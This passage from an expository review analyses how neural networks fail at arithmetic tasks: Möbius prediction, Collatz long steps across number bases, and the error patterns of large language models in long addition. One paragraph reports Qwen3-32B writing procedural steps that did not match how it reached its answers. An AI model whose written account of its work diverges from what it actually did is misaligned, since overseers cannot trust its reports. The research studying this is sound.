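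Lowry-Duda concludes that the network detects small prime divisors and uses them to guess whether n has a square factor. An odd number is squarefree with probability 81.1%. An even number is squarefree only if half of it is odd and squarefree, which halves the probability to 40.5%. Answering "not squarefree" for even numbers and "squarefree" for odd ones is right 70.3% of the time.

### Testing the explanation

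The overall accuracy fits this rule well, but the errors within each class do not. Lowry-Duda gives the counts of correct answers for 20,000 test numbers, which can be compared with what several rules predict:

| When the rule answers "not squarefree" | Right on numbers with a square factor | Right on squarefree numbers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| n is divisible by 4 | 64% | 100% | 85.8% |
| n is even | 76% | 67% | 70.3% |
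| n is even and divisible by an odd prime up to 47 | 58% | 78% | 70.2% |
| Measured | 59% | 78% | 70.6% |

The first rule shows that the network was not detecting square factors. A network that answered "not squarefree" only when it found one would never misclassify a squarefree number, but this network misclassified about 22% of them.

The second and third rules have almost the same overall accuracy because they disagree only on even numbers with no small odd prime factor. Half of these are multiples of 4, and very few have any other square factor, so almost exactly half are squarefree. A network can therefore give either answer for all of them with almost no effect on its accuracy. With any odd-prime cutoff of 23 or more, accuracy stays between 70.1% and 70.3%, while the share of numbers with a square factor that the rule classifies correctly ranges from 55% to 76%.

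The match with the third rule is still weak evidence for it, because the cutoff of 47 was chosen to fit the measured errors. A network that combined all the remainders into a probability and broke near-ties at random could produce similar totals. A better test would use squarefree numbers of the form 2p and 6p, where p is a large prime, because the second rule gets both kinds wrong, while the third gets 2p right and 6p wrong. Changing only the remainder modulo 2 in the input would show directly how much the answer depends on it.

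### The missing sign

None of this helps predict the sign of μ. A program that answers 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones would score 50% on μ, close to the network's 51%. The network sometimes answered −1, but Lowry-Duda found that it seemed to choose between 1 and −1 at random, with no consistent preference as training went on. When both training and test data contained only squarefree numbers, accuracy was again about 50%, which is now chance level because the two remaining answers, 1 and −1, are equally common.

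Pozdnyakov's *Predicting root numbers with neural networks* (2024) mentions an earlier attempt to learn the closely related Liouville function, which gives the parity of the number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. That attempt ran into similar difficulty. Lowry-Duda has since challenged others to distinguish μ = 1 from μ = −1 with more than 51% accuracy, using inputs that are quick to compute from n.

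*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) partly explains the failures. It proves that μ has almost no correlation with any of a large family of simple functions of the remainders or digits of n. In binary, these functions are the products of bits in the Walsh–Fourier expansion. It follows that a fully connected network trained with noisy gradient descent for a reasonable number of steps will almost certainly not do noticeably better than a constant output of 0 once the input has enough remainders or digits.

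The theorem concerns squared error, so it does not conflict with Lowry-Duda's 51% accuracy. A network can raise its accuracy by recognising likely zeros, but if it cannot distinguish 1 from −1, it still minimises its squared error by outputting 0 everywhere.

The proof also does not cover ordinary transformers, which learn their own representation of each token, although Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too. The difficulty depends on which prime factors are counted. The parity of the number of factors of 2 is easy to predict better than chance from binary digits, because that number equals the count of zeros at the end.

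## The Collatz step: correct arithmetic with the wrong loop length

The number of zeros at the end of a binary number is also the number of times one can halve it before reaching an odd number. Charton and Narayanan gave their transformers a task that includes repeated halving. The task combines two simple operations and repeats each a number of times that depends on the input. Most of the transformers' wrong answers match the results of performing the operations correctly but too few times.

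### Two loops

Take a positive integer n. If n is odd, replace it with (3n + 1)/2, and if it is even, replace it with n/2. Repeating this produces the Collatz sequence of n. According to a famous unproved conjecture, every such sequence eventually reaches 1, but the conjecture plays no part in the experiment. The networks had to predict a single long Collatz step, which starts from an odd number and consists of two loops:

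1. Apply (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. This takes k repetitions.
2. Halve the result until it is odd. This takes k′ repetitions.

For n = 27, the first loop gives 41 and 62 and the second gives 31, so k = 2 and k′ = 1. For n = 53, the first loop gives 80 and the second gives 40, 20, 10 and 5, so k = 1 and k′ = 4.

The first loop is easier to follow through n + 1, because each repetition multiplies n + 1 by 3/2. That removes one factor of 2, and the loop ends when none is left. So k is the number of factors of 2 in n + 1, which is also the number of ones at the end of n in binary. For example, 27 is 11011 and ends in two ones. The result of the whole step is

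((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′.

The second length, k′, also depends only on the last few bits. Write n + 1 as 2^k × m, where m is odd. The first loop ends at 3^k × m − 1, and the last k′ + 1 bits of m are enough to tell whether this number has exactly k′ factors of 2. Those bits of m correspond to the last k + k′ + 1 bits of n. Each pair (k, k′) has exactly one such ending, so it covers 1/2^(k+k′) of all odd numbers:

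| k | k′ | Binary ending | Share of odd numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 001 | 25% | 9 → 14 → 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1011 | 12.5% | 11 → 17 → 26 → 13 |
| 1 | 2 | 1101 | 12.5% | 13 → 20 → 10 → 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 00111 | 6.25% | 7 → 11 → 17 → 26 → 13 |
| 1 | 3 | 00101 | 6.25% | 5 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10011 | 6.25% | 19 → 29 → 44 → 22 → 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 101111 | 3.1% | 47 → 71 → 107 → 161 → 242 → 121 |

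The networks' successes led Charton and Narayanan to suspect that the ending determines k′, and they then proved it. Their theorem gives a quick way to find k′. When k = 1, k′ is one less than the number of bits of n that match the repeating string …010101, counting from the right, before the first difference. The number 53 is 110101, which matches in five places, so k′ = 4. Each larger k has its own, longer repeating string. In *Mathematical Discovery*, Charton relates the theorem to a 2006 result by Kontorovich and Sinai.

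Within one class, the whole step reduces to a single formula, such as (3n + 1)/4 for numbers ending in 001 or (9n + 5)/8 for numbers ending in 1011. A network could therefore give the right answer without running a loop. Saying that a network "uses" certain loop lengths means only that its answers match the formulas for those lengths.

### The same levels in every base

Charton and Narayanan tested each of their 56 models, one for every base from 2 to 57, on 100,000 new odd numbers below a trillion. The first 50 million odd numbers have 23.5 million different answers, so a network can't succeed by choosing from a short list of possible answers, the way it can with greatest common divisors.

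The best models, in bases 16, 24 and 32, were right on 99.7% of inputs. Accuracy was at least 88% in every even base except 38. Odd bases did worse, from 25% in base 3 and 37% in base 11 to 89% in base 33, and most of their accuracies were close to 56, 71 or 82%. During training, accuracy in all bases rose through the same levels in sudden jumps.

Each level corresponds to a set of binary endings. The base-11 model was 99.9% accurate on inputs ending in 001 (remainder 1 or 9 on division by 16), 96.6% accurate on those ending in 1011 (remainder 11), and less than 1% accurate on all others. Together, these two endings cover 37.5% of odd numbers. Models at the next level had also learned 1101 and 00111, and those at the 71% level had learned all seven classes in the table above.

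The order was the same in every base, so models with equal accuracy made their errors on nearly the same inputs. The two models mentioned earlier that were right or wrong together on 98% of inputs used bases 15 and 17, and both were about 82% accurate.

Charton and Narayanan describe this learning as a series of splits, one binary digit at a time. At first a model treats all odd numbers alike and uses k = k′ = 1. It then separates numbers ending in 01 from numbers ending in 11, and uses k = 2 and k′ = 1 for those ending in 11. Once it distinguishes three bits, it uses these lengths:

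| Last three bits | k used | k′ used | Lengths that fit the bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | k = 1, k′ = 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | k = 1, k′ ≥ 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | k = 2, k′ ≥ 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | k ≥ 3, k′ ≥ 1 |

The model always uses the smallest lengths that fit. These lengths are also the most common, because each extra repetition halves the share of inputs. The greatest-common-divisor models similarly gave the most common answer in each class.

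### Halving too few times

The base-27 model distinguished only the last four bits. It was right for k′ up to 3 when k = 1, for k′ up to 2 when k = 2, and only for k′ = 1 when k was 3 or 4. The last four bits of 53 are 0101, which fit k = 1 with any k′ of at least 3. The model should therefore halve 80 three times instead of four and answer 10, twice the correct answer of 5. A real model might handle 53 differently, because numbers this short hardly ever occurred in training, but the same rule applies to long numbers ending in 110101. For numbers with k = 1 and k′ = 6, the answer should be eight times too large.

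Charton and Narayanan found this by dividing each wrong answer by the right one. In most odd bases, the ratio was exactly a small power of two in about 70% of errors. With answers this long, such an exact ratio is very unlikely to occur by chance. In base 27, the model made a power-of-two error on 99% of the inputs where the rule predicts one.

The rule also predicts how common these errors are. Suppose a model distinguishes j bits. If k is less than j, it halves too few times whenever k′ is greater than j − k, which happens for 1/2^j of all inputs for each such k. If k equals j, it halves too few times whenever k′ is greater than 1, which adds another 1/2^(j+1). The total share of power-of-two errors is

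(2j − 1) / 2^(j+1).

Inputs with k greater than j make up another 1/2^j, and the model gets these wrong too. This leaves an accuracy of 1 − (2j + 1)/2^(j+1). One whole number per model is enough to predict both rates:

| Bits distinguished | Base | Accuracy: predicted | Accuracy: measured | Power-of-two errors: predicted | Power-of-two errors: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
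| 2 | 11 | 37.5% | 37.3% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 19 | 56.3% | 55.9% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 27 | 71.9% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 9 | 82.8% | 82.6% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| 6 | 33 | 89.8% | 88.6% | 8.6% | 8.0% |

Not every model fits a whole number of bits. The base-57 model ended at 65.3%, close to the 65.6% a model would score after making two of the three splits between the third and fourth levels.

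### Stopping the first loop too early

When k is larger than any value a model has learned, the model usually answers as if k were its largest learned value and k′ were 1. Charton and Narayanan call these hard errors. For example, 31 is 11111 in binary, and its long step is 31 → 47 → 71 → 107 → 161 → 242 → 121, with k = 5. A model whose largest learned k is 4 would stop the first loop at 161 and halve it, which gives 80.5. It can only write whole numbers, so it should answer 80 or 81, about two-thirds of the correct 121.

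Each missing repetition of the first loop multiplies the answer by about 2/3, and each missing halving doubles it. The hard errors clustered around ratios made up of these two factors. The largest learned k with k′ = 1 explained 92% of hard errors in base 27, 90% in base 19, 86% in base 38 and 82% in base 26. Most of the remaining hard errors in base 26 also matched some wrong pair of lengths, such as k = 7 and k′ = 1.

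The two kinds of error explain why about a quarter of the base-27 model's answers were even. Power-of-two errors should make up 21.9% of all answers, and they are always even because each is an odd number multiplied by 2, 4 or 8. In a hard error, the model has to round a number ending in .5, which should give an even result about half the time. Hard errors make up 6.25% of answers, so they add 3.1 percentage points. The predicted total is 25.0%, and the measured share was 25.1%.

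### Errors in even bases

In an even base, the last digit shows whether a number is odd. All the training answers were odd, so the models learned to end almost every answer with an odd digit. This conflicts with the power-of-two errors, which would be even. Of the base-26 model's 10,675 errors, only 328 were exact power-of-two multiples of the correct answer. Another 6,004 differed from such a multiple by a small odd number, less than 0.1% of the answer.

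In 80% of these near misses, the difference was 1, 13 or 169, which in base 26 are 1, half the base and the square of half the base. Base 38 had the same pattern, with 1, 19 and 361. Charton and Narayanan interpret these differences as rounding errors caused by the preference for odd answers. The 13 may also reflect how halving works in base 26, where an odd digit adds 13 to the digit on its right. A model that mishandled one such digit would be off by 13.

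In about 2,500 further errors, the base-26 model halved too few times and also ended its answer one or two digits early, which divides the answer by roughly 26 or 676. With these included, halving too few times accounts for about 80% of the model's errors, similar to the share in many odd bases.

The best models made a different kind of error. In base 24, the model got only 243 of the 100,000 test numbers wrong, mostly those with large k. It never succeeded when k was 11 or more. A wrong loop length would usually put an answer off by a factor such as 2 or 2/3, but 84% of these wrong answers were within 1% of the right one. In one case the correct digits were 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 3, 20, 2, 20, 1, and the model wrote 8, 8 instead of 3, 20.

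Answers this close suggest that the model used the right loop lengths but made an arithmetic error. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the hard part of the task is the loop lengths, not the arithmetic. That describes most of their models well, but the few remaining errors in the best bases seem to be in the arithmetic.

They estimate that their analysis covers 97% of errors on average, though their summary attributes only "over 90%" to wrong loop lengths. Because the errors are so regular, they also say that their models never hallucinate, meaning that the models do not invent arbitrary answers. They contrast this with language models and attribute the difference to training only on correct examples. The experiment did not test that explanation, since every model was trained this way.

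### Simpler tasks and different training data

Charton and Narayanan then changed the task to find out where the difficulty lies. In one test, models predicted only the result of the first loop. Accuracy was higher on average but still rose in steps, now near 50, 75, 87.5 and 94%. The base-13 model stopped at 50.5% and treated almost every input as if k were 1. The steps therefore occur even without the second loop, although k′ is harder to read from the input than k.

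In another test, models had to give only k and k′, with no arithmetic. Models in bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 scored 100%, because the final binary digits are easy to read in those bases. But every odd-base model always answered k = k′ = 1 and stayed at 25%. Many even-base models also did worse than on the full task. The base-46 model scored about 56%, compared with at least 88% when it had to compute the whole step.

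Removing the arithmetic made the odd-base models' results worse, which is strong evidence that arithmetic was not what held them back. It is also a reason not to conclude from the error pattern that these models store k and k′ as separate quantities. Charton and Narayanan suggest that training gets stuck on the constant answer. That answer gets both lengths right on 25% of inputs and at least one right on 75%, so small changes to the weights may bring little improvement. The full task has no such easy answer. They did not test this explanation directly.

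Charton and Narayanan ran the base-conversion test described in the previous section to find out whether the models first convert the input to binary. Every conversion model that started from an odd base scored below 0.2%.

However, a number near a trillion has 40 binary digits, and the conversion models had to get every digit right. The base-27 model needed only the last four binary digits, so the test does not rule out a method that finds only those four.

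Large values of k are rare among random numbers, so the models might have missed them for lack of examples. In the last test, Charton and Narayanan therefore trained models on data in which every k from 1 to 16 was equally common, and on data rebalanced more mildly, with the frequency of k proportional to 1/k. They still tested the models on random numbers.

More examples with large k did not generally improve accuracy. With equal frequencies, accuracy in base 50 fell from 89.5% to 49.3%, though base 24 improved slightly to 100%. The milder change left average accuracy in even bases about the same. Odd-base models reached at most 1.3% accuracy with either kind of data.

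A shortage of examples alone cannot explain the odd-base failures. In the milder data, about 15% of examples still had k = k′ = 1, but the odd-base models did not learn even that class. Charton and Narayanan suggest that these models need the natural distribution, in which each further repetition is half as common, before they can learn the classes one after another.

### A follow-up with single steps

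Apparently no one has published an independent replication of these results. The closest follow-up is *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, whose author, Laura Gomezjurado Gonzalez, thanks Charton for guidance. Her main experiments use a single step, n/2 for even numbers and 3n + 1 for odd ones, so they don't involve loops of varying length. With enough different training numbers, the transformers reached essentially full accuracy in all six bases she tested.

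This supports the view that loop lengths make the long step difficult. However, the six bases were all even, so the comparison leaves out the bases in which the long-step models did worst. It also covers only numbers up to 200,000.

With too little training data, the single-step models did make arithmetic errors. In bases 8 and 16, accuracy on odd inputs fell as the longest possible chain of carries grew. Such chains do not arise when 3 divides the base, for much the same reason as in the division task described earlier. This may help explain why the long-step models did better in bases 12 and 36 than in 40 and 56, even though 40 and 56 are divisible by a higher power of two and so their last digit reveals more of the binary ending.

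### How odd bases reveal a binary ending

Charton, in *Transformers for Mathematical Discovery*, lists as a mystery how a base-27 model can learn remainders modulo 8 or 16. The last four bits of a number are its remainder modulo 16. In base 27, with digits d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on from the right, that remainder is

d₀ + 11d₁ + 9d₂ + 3d₃ + d₄ + … (modulo 16),

because the powers of 27 leave remainders 1, 11, 9 and 3 in a repeating cycle. Numbers just below a trillion have nine digits in base 27, and changing any one of them by 1 changes the remainder. The model must therefore combine all the digits, as in parity, or find some equivalent shortcut.

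Some odd bases may do well because they make a number's last bits easy to compute. The best odd base, 33, is one more than 32, so every power of 33 leaves remainder 1 modulo 32, and a number has the same last five bits as the sum of its digits. Bases 9 and 17, which are one more than 8 and 16, also did well. Base 45 did equally well without this advantage, but it drops to 71.8% in a second list of accuracies, which Charton and Narayanan use as a baseline for the tests with different training data. Bases 9, 17 and 33 remain the three best odd bases in that list.

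The same list gives 36.9% for base 7, compared with 70.2% in the main results, so a base's final level can vary considerably. With so few runs, the advantage of bases 9, 17 and 33 could be a coincidence. Training several models in each of bases 31, 33 and 35 would test this more directly, because numbers have almost the same lengths in these bases but the digit weights differ.

Charton and Narayanan did not examine their models' weights or internal activity. They also used a single architecture and a single function, so the step-by-step learning of binary endings may not carry over to other networks or tasks.

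A next step would be to train a probe to read the remainder modulo 16 from a base-27 network. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that, in base 8, probes read this remainder perfectly from a trained network, an untrained network with random weights, and the raw digits. The last two base-8 digits determine the remainder, so the probes' success was not evidence of learning. In base 27 the remainder depends on every digit, so a probe would be more informative, but only if it did clearly better on the trained network than on an untrained one.

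## Long addition in large language models

Large language models make mistakes even in plain addition when the numbers are long, whereas most of Charton and Narayanan's transformers did the arithmetic correctly but got the loop lengths wrong. In the most detailed study, Bie and colleagues at Google gave six models 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, then retested one of the models with a programming tool. The two numbers in each sum had the same length and were otherwise random, and the prompt asked for only the answer.

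Without the tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made noticeably many errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Models sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts, but none raised accuracy significantly. They do not report how much hidden reasoning the models did before answering, so it is unclear whether errors arose in a single run of the network or in a chain of unseen steps.

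In every model, more than half of the wrong answers were either close-carry errors or misalignments:

| Model | Digits per token | Errors of these two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. The token sizes for Claude and Gemini are inferred largely from the token counts their developers' interfaces give for numbers of different lengths.

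### How the errors were sorted

Bie and colleagues identify close-carry errors by comparing the model's answer with the correct sum from left to right and checking only the first wrong digit. If the lengths differ, they first add leading zeros to the shorter number. They count the error as a close carry if that digit is 1 too large and the column to its right sums to 9, or if it is 1 too small and the column to its right sums to 10.

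In 276 + 527 = 803, the middle column adds up to 10, including the carry, so every answer from 700 to 799 counts as a close-carry error. In 199 + 199 = 398, the column sums are 18, 19 and 3, so no wrong answer counts as one.

To find misalignments, they shift one of the two numbers by 1 to 10 places against the other, add the results, and compare each shifted sum with the model's answer. For numbers A and B and a shift of s places, the shifted sum is

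A × 10^max(0, s) + B × 10^max(0, −s).

A positive s puts zeros at the end of A, and a negative s puts them at the end of B. The answer counts as misaligned if its first six digits match any of the 20 shifted sums. For 555555 + 123456, where the correct sum is 679011, three of them are:

| Shift | Numbers added | Result | Digits that must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 555555 + 1234560 | 1790115 | 179011 |
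| 1 | 5555550 + 123456 | 5679006 | 567900 |
| 3 | 555555000 + 123456 | 555678456 | 555678 |

Six digits are enough because models tend to make further mistakes as they continue, so long exact matches are rare. An answer that repeats one of the two numbers doesn't count.

Some models also produced runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long. Each wrong answer goes into the first category that fits, in the order runaway, misalignment, close carry.

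### Accidental matches

A random answer has about a 0.002% chance of passing the misalignment test, because at most 20 of the roughly one million possible six-digit openings would match. Across all the models, 8,624 answers passed.

However, wrong answers are not random numbers. When the shift is six places or more, the shifted sum normally begins with the first six digits of A or B, so a model that starts by copying one of the numbers and then makes errors would count as misaligned. This is unlikely to explain most of the matches, since the usual shift in most models was one or three places.

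Bie and colleagues give no accidental rate for close carries, but it can be calculated. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9, nine add up to 8, and nine add up to 10. The column sum is therefore 9 or 10 with a probability of 19%, with or without a carry from the right. If the first wrong digit in an answer were random, it would be the one that a close carry requires in one case out of nine, so about 2% of errors would meet the definition by chance. Even if every first wrong digit were off by exactly 1, only half would be off in the required direction, and the rate would be just under 10%. Among the 8,624 misaligned answers, 543 (6%) also met the definition of a close carry, which is within this range.

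The close-carry test ignores everything after the first wrong digit, so the rest of the answer provides a further check. For sums of 40 to 80 digits, Bie and colleagues measured the edit distance between each wrong answer and the correct one, which is the number of single-digit changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. In most models, the wrong answers formed two groups. Those only a few edits away were often close-carry errors, as expected from a local slip, and many of those far away were misalignments.

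### Shifts by one token

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, like GPT-4's, splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so a 60-digit number becomes 20 three-digit tokens, while a 61-digit number ends with a single-digit token. The misalignment rates of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 all rose and fell with a period of three digits. The models with only single-digit tokens did not show this pattern.

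The size of the shift also depends on the tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often misaligned the numbers by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which in each case is the length of one full token. This is stronger evidence of the tokens' effect than the periodic pattern in accuracy, because it comes from the wrong answers. In every model except GPT-5, the shift nearly always made the first number the longer one. Bie and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from the common habit of writing the longer number first.

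However, tokens of mixed length cannot be the main cause of misalignment, because the models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may help, and that a short token at the end cancels part of the benefit. But Dutulescu and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic results.

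Comparing Gemini with GPT-5 cannot isolate the effect of tokenization, because the models differ in many other ways. Singh and Strouse describe an experiment that would isolate it, in which the same architecture is trained on the same data with different ways of splitting numbers into tokens. They note that this would be expensive and hard to make fair. Three-digit tokens fit more numerical text into the same number of tokens, so the models would differ in either the amount of training data or the amount of computation.

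An easier test would be to add commas to the numbers in GPT-5's prompts, which would move the short token from the end of each number to the front. Bie and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Do carries fail independently?

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of close-carry errors. At each close carry, the language model makes a mistake with the same probability p, regardless of what happened at the others, and it gets every other digit right. A sum with m close carries then comes out correct with probability

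(1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.02 and m = 15, this is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%.

Since each column of a random sum has a 19% chance of being a close carry, the average accuracy on d-digit sums would be about (1 − 0.19p)^d. For p = 0.02, that gives 93% at 20 digits, 83% at 50 and 68% at 100. A model with a fixed 0.38% chance of getting each digit wrong would produce the same curve. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) plots accuracy by length for Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini models, but such plots cannot show whether close carries cause the errors.

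For a better test, Bie and colleagues looked at where the first error falls. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and excluded answers with other kinds of error. They chose p for each model to match its error rate on these sums. The chance of i correct close carries followed by a mistake should be p(1 − p)^i. For p = 0.02, this falls from 2% at the first close carry to 1.5% at the fifteenth.

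The predictions fit Gemma 3 27B best and were often close for the other models. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, which is consistent with their generally higher accuracy on the final digits. For those models, p must vary across positions in the sum.

Different accounts would also pass this test. Suppose a model fails at 4% of close carries in half of the sums and never fails in the other half. The share of sums in which it makes its first error would fall from 2% at the first close carry to 1.1% at the fifteenth. If the selected sums came from the original 10,000, each model had about 430 of them, and this account would differ from the one being tested by only one or two errors at the fifteenth close carry.

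The test also cannot show that all close carries are equally hard. In 10 of the 19, the two digits add up to 9, so whether to carry depends entirely on the columns further right. These should be harder for a model with limited lookahead, and *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports limited lookahead in models with single-digit tokens. But if the harder and easier carries are mixed at random along the sum, the first errors can follow the same curve, with p as the average of the two error rates.

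A model whose errors are independent between columns may still give the same answer when asked the same sum again. Bie and colleagues sent each sum to each model only once, so their results cannot show whether this happens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each addition and multiplication problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once, so failures must be more concentrated on particular problems in some models than in others.

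### The fourth digit in GPT-3.5

Earlier GPT models made a more regular error on much shorter numbers. Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on numbers of seven to nine digits, with up to eight solved examples in the prompt. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

GPT-3.5 did about equally well when spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs replaced the commas, so the familiarity of commas in ordinary text probably doesn't explain the improvement. Singh and Strouse also tested whether the extra tokens helped by giving the network more computation before it answered. They added separators that kept the original groups and, in another test, put extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change brought the improvement that commas did.

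GPT-3.5 failed mainly when the sum had more digits than either number being added. When the numbers were written without commas, it got only 8.25% of these sums right. Nearly all the wrong answers had the correct length, and in every one of those the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit was slightly more likely to be off by 1 than by any other amount, but the errors otherwise followed no clear pattern.

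One of their examples suggests a reason:

| Number | Tokens without commas | Tokens with commas, leaving out the commas |
|---|---|---|
| 8302080 | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| 3529456 | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Sum: 11831536 | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

Without commas, the first tokens of the two numbers, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, and a carry from the right makes this 1183. Only 118 fits into the first token of the answer, so the fourth digit, 3, starts the second token, although it comes mostly from the first token of each number. With commas, every token of the answer lines up with the tokens above it.

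Singh and Strouse attribute the errors to the mismatch between the tokens of the numbers being added and those of the answer, but they were surprised that the errors were concentrated on the fourth digit. They take this as a sign that the model follows some systematic procedure and does not just approximate from similar sums in its training data. The effect was weaker in GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presume is a smaller model.

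GPT-3.5's fault cannot explain the periodic pattern in GPT-5's accuracy. When two random numbers have the same length, their sum is one digit longer about 60% of the time, and the extra digit shifts the answer's tokens regardless of the numbers' length. The fault would therefore lower accuracy at every length, including multiples of three.

### Why the number of carries hardly matters

Singh and Strouse also sorted their sums by the number of carries and found no trend in accuracy. This does not necessarily contradict the later finding that carries cause many of the errors, because the number of carries is a poor predictor of the number of close carries. For example, 888 + 888 has three carries but no close carry, because its column sums are 16, 17 and 17. In 454 + 545, there are no carries, but all three columns add up to 9.

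In random sums, the chance that a column adds up to 9 or 10 is between 18% and 20%, whether or not a carry enters the column and whether or not one leaves it. Sums with many carries therefore contain about as many close carries as sums of the same length with few. If a model failed only at close carries, its accuracy would barely change with the total number of carries.

GPT-3.5 made some carry errors. With commas in the numbers, it missed 25 of 1,300 sums, and 24 of these answers had a digit that was off by 1, always the last digit of a token. A wrong carry from the next token produces this kind of error. The numbers were short, and a typical sum had only one or two close carries, so 25 errors would have been too few to reveal a weak trend.

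The two studies therefore differ mainly in the type of misalignment. GPT-3.5 had trouble fitting the answer into its tokens, whereas the later models shifted entire numbers relative to each other.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) provides further evidence that the number of carries is a poor measure of difficulty. Dalton tested three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on sums of two, four and six digits. The models did best (96.8 to 100% correct) on sums in which a carry runs through every column, and worst (65.6 to 73.8%) on sums whose digits suggest carrying but produce no long chain of carries.

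This does not mean that long chains are easy in general. The test set contained 9999 + 1, presumably as one of the long chains, and the same sum appears in the model's public training data. Regular sums like this may be easy because a model can recognise them without working through the carries. There were only 98 different sums at each length, so a few such cases could raise the score of a whole class.

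### Writing out the steps

Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 could correct for the way it tokenizes numbers by repeating the question with commas before answering. When given examples of this, it did almost as well as when the question already contained commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less.

Longer written calculations have had mixed results. On problems where the model finished its response both with and without steps, Dalton found that writing steps raised the accuracy of the fully trained version of Olmo from 86.9% to 93.1%. Accuracy at the two earlier training stages did not change significantly. In a different test, the models had to write the digits of the answer from right to left, so that each carry would be available before the digit that depends on it. The fully trained model got 56.9% of these sums right, compared with 85.9% of sums in the usual format.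 The two formats used different sums, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the unfamiliar order reduced accuracy more than having the carries earlier improved it.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested open models on sums of 5 to 35 digits. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 26% right when it answered directly and 14% when it wrote out steps of its own choosing. Its optional thinking mode was off in both cases. Accuracy rose to 39% when the prompt also gave an exact procedure for adding column by column and required the model to record every intermediate state.

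However, the model was not following the procedure. It recorded the correct carry only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same carry, and the correct output digit only 14.2% of the time. For 55900 + 40560, it recorded a zero as the output digit at every step, ended in a state that would give 100000, and then gave the correct answer, 96460. Of its 594 correct answers, only 28 agreed with its final state.

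For this model, a wrong carry in the written steps is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. Its higher accuracy with the procedure might come from the extra tokens or from repeating the numbers, and Barman and colleagues did not separate these effects. The other models they tested were almost never more accurate with the procedure than with the better of the two simpler prompts.

### Models released since

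Bie and colleagues studied models from 2024 and 2025, and apparently no one has sorted the errors of newer models in the same way. The closest results are in a survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), which includes tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of task and number format. When the numbers were longer than the benchmark's standard range, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 40.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 82.2% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

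Hidden reasoning can change such results considerably, as it did for Gemini 3. With minimal thinking, the model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 63.4% on the longer numbers. With the high setting, it fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%, but the model used about 21 times as many tokens per question. The scores combine addition with tasks such as comparing fractions and counting digits, so they do not measure how well these models add.

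Models do better on addition in some other recent tests, partly because those tests are less demanding. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* reports excellent results on addition with and without reasoning, but it gives credit for arithmetic answers close to the correct value, and a failed carry far from the leading digit of a long sum changes the value very little. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests models without written reasoning on nested calculations that start from numbers between −99 and 99, which are too short for digit misalignment to matter.

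To compare newer models with those Bie and colleagues studied, an experimenter would need to use sums of the same lengths, require exact answers and fix the amount of hidden reasoning. Counting the errors in each class could then show whether reasoning removes misalignments and close-carry errors equally, which a rise in overall accuracy would not show.

### Code and calculators

When a model can run code, it only has to copy the two numbers into a program and copy the result back. This is a large improvement for anyone who only needs the sum, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro made occasional tool errors. Bie and colleagues accept that tools or special training could probably fix addition, but they doubt that correcting each weakness after someone discovers it will make general-purpose systems reliable.

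*IGC* describes a calculator inside Llama 3.1 8B that removes the need for a separate program. The calculator's arithmetic is exact, but it must receive each digit in the correct place. Because this model groups digits from the left, the system needs an extra step to find where each number ends and shift it to the correct magnitude. An error in that step would give the exact sum of the wrong numbers, as in misalignment.

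## Why carries fail inside the network

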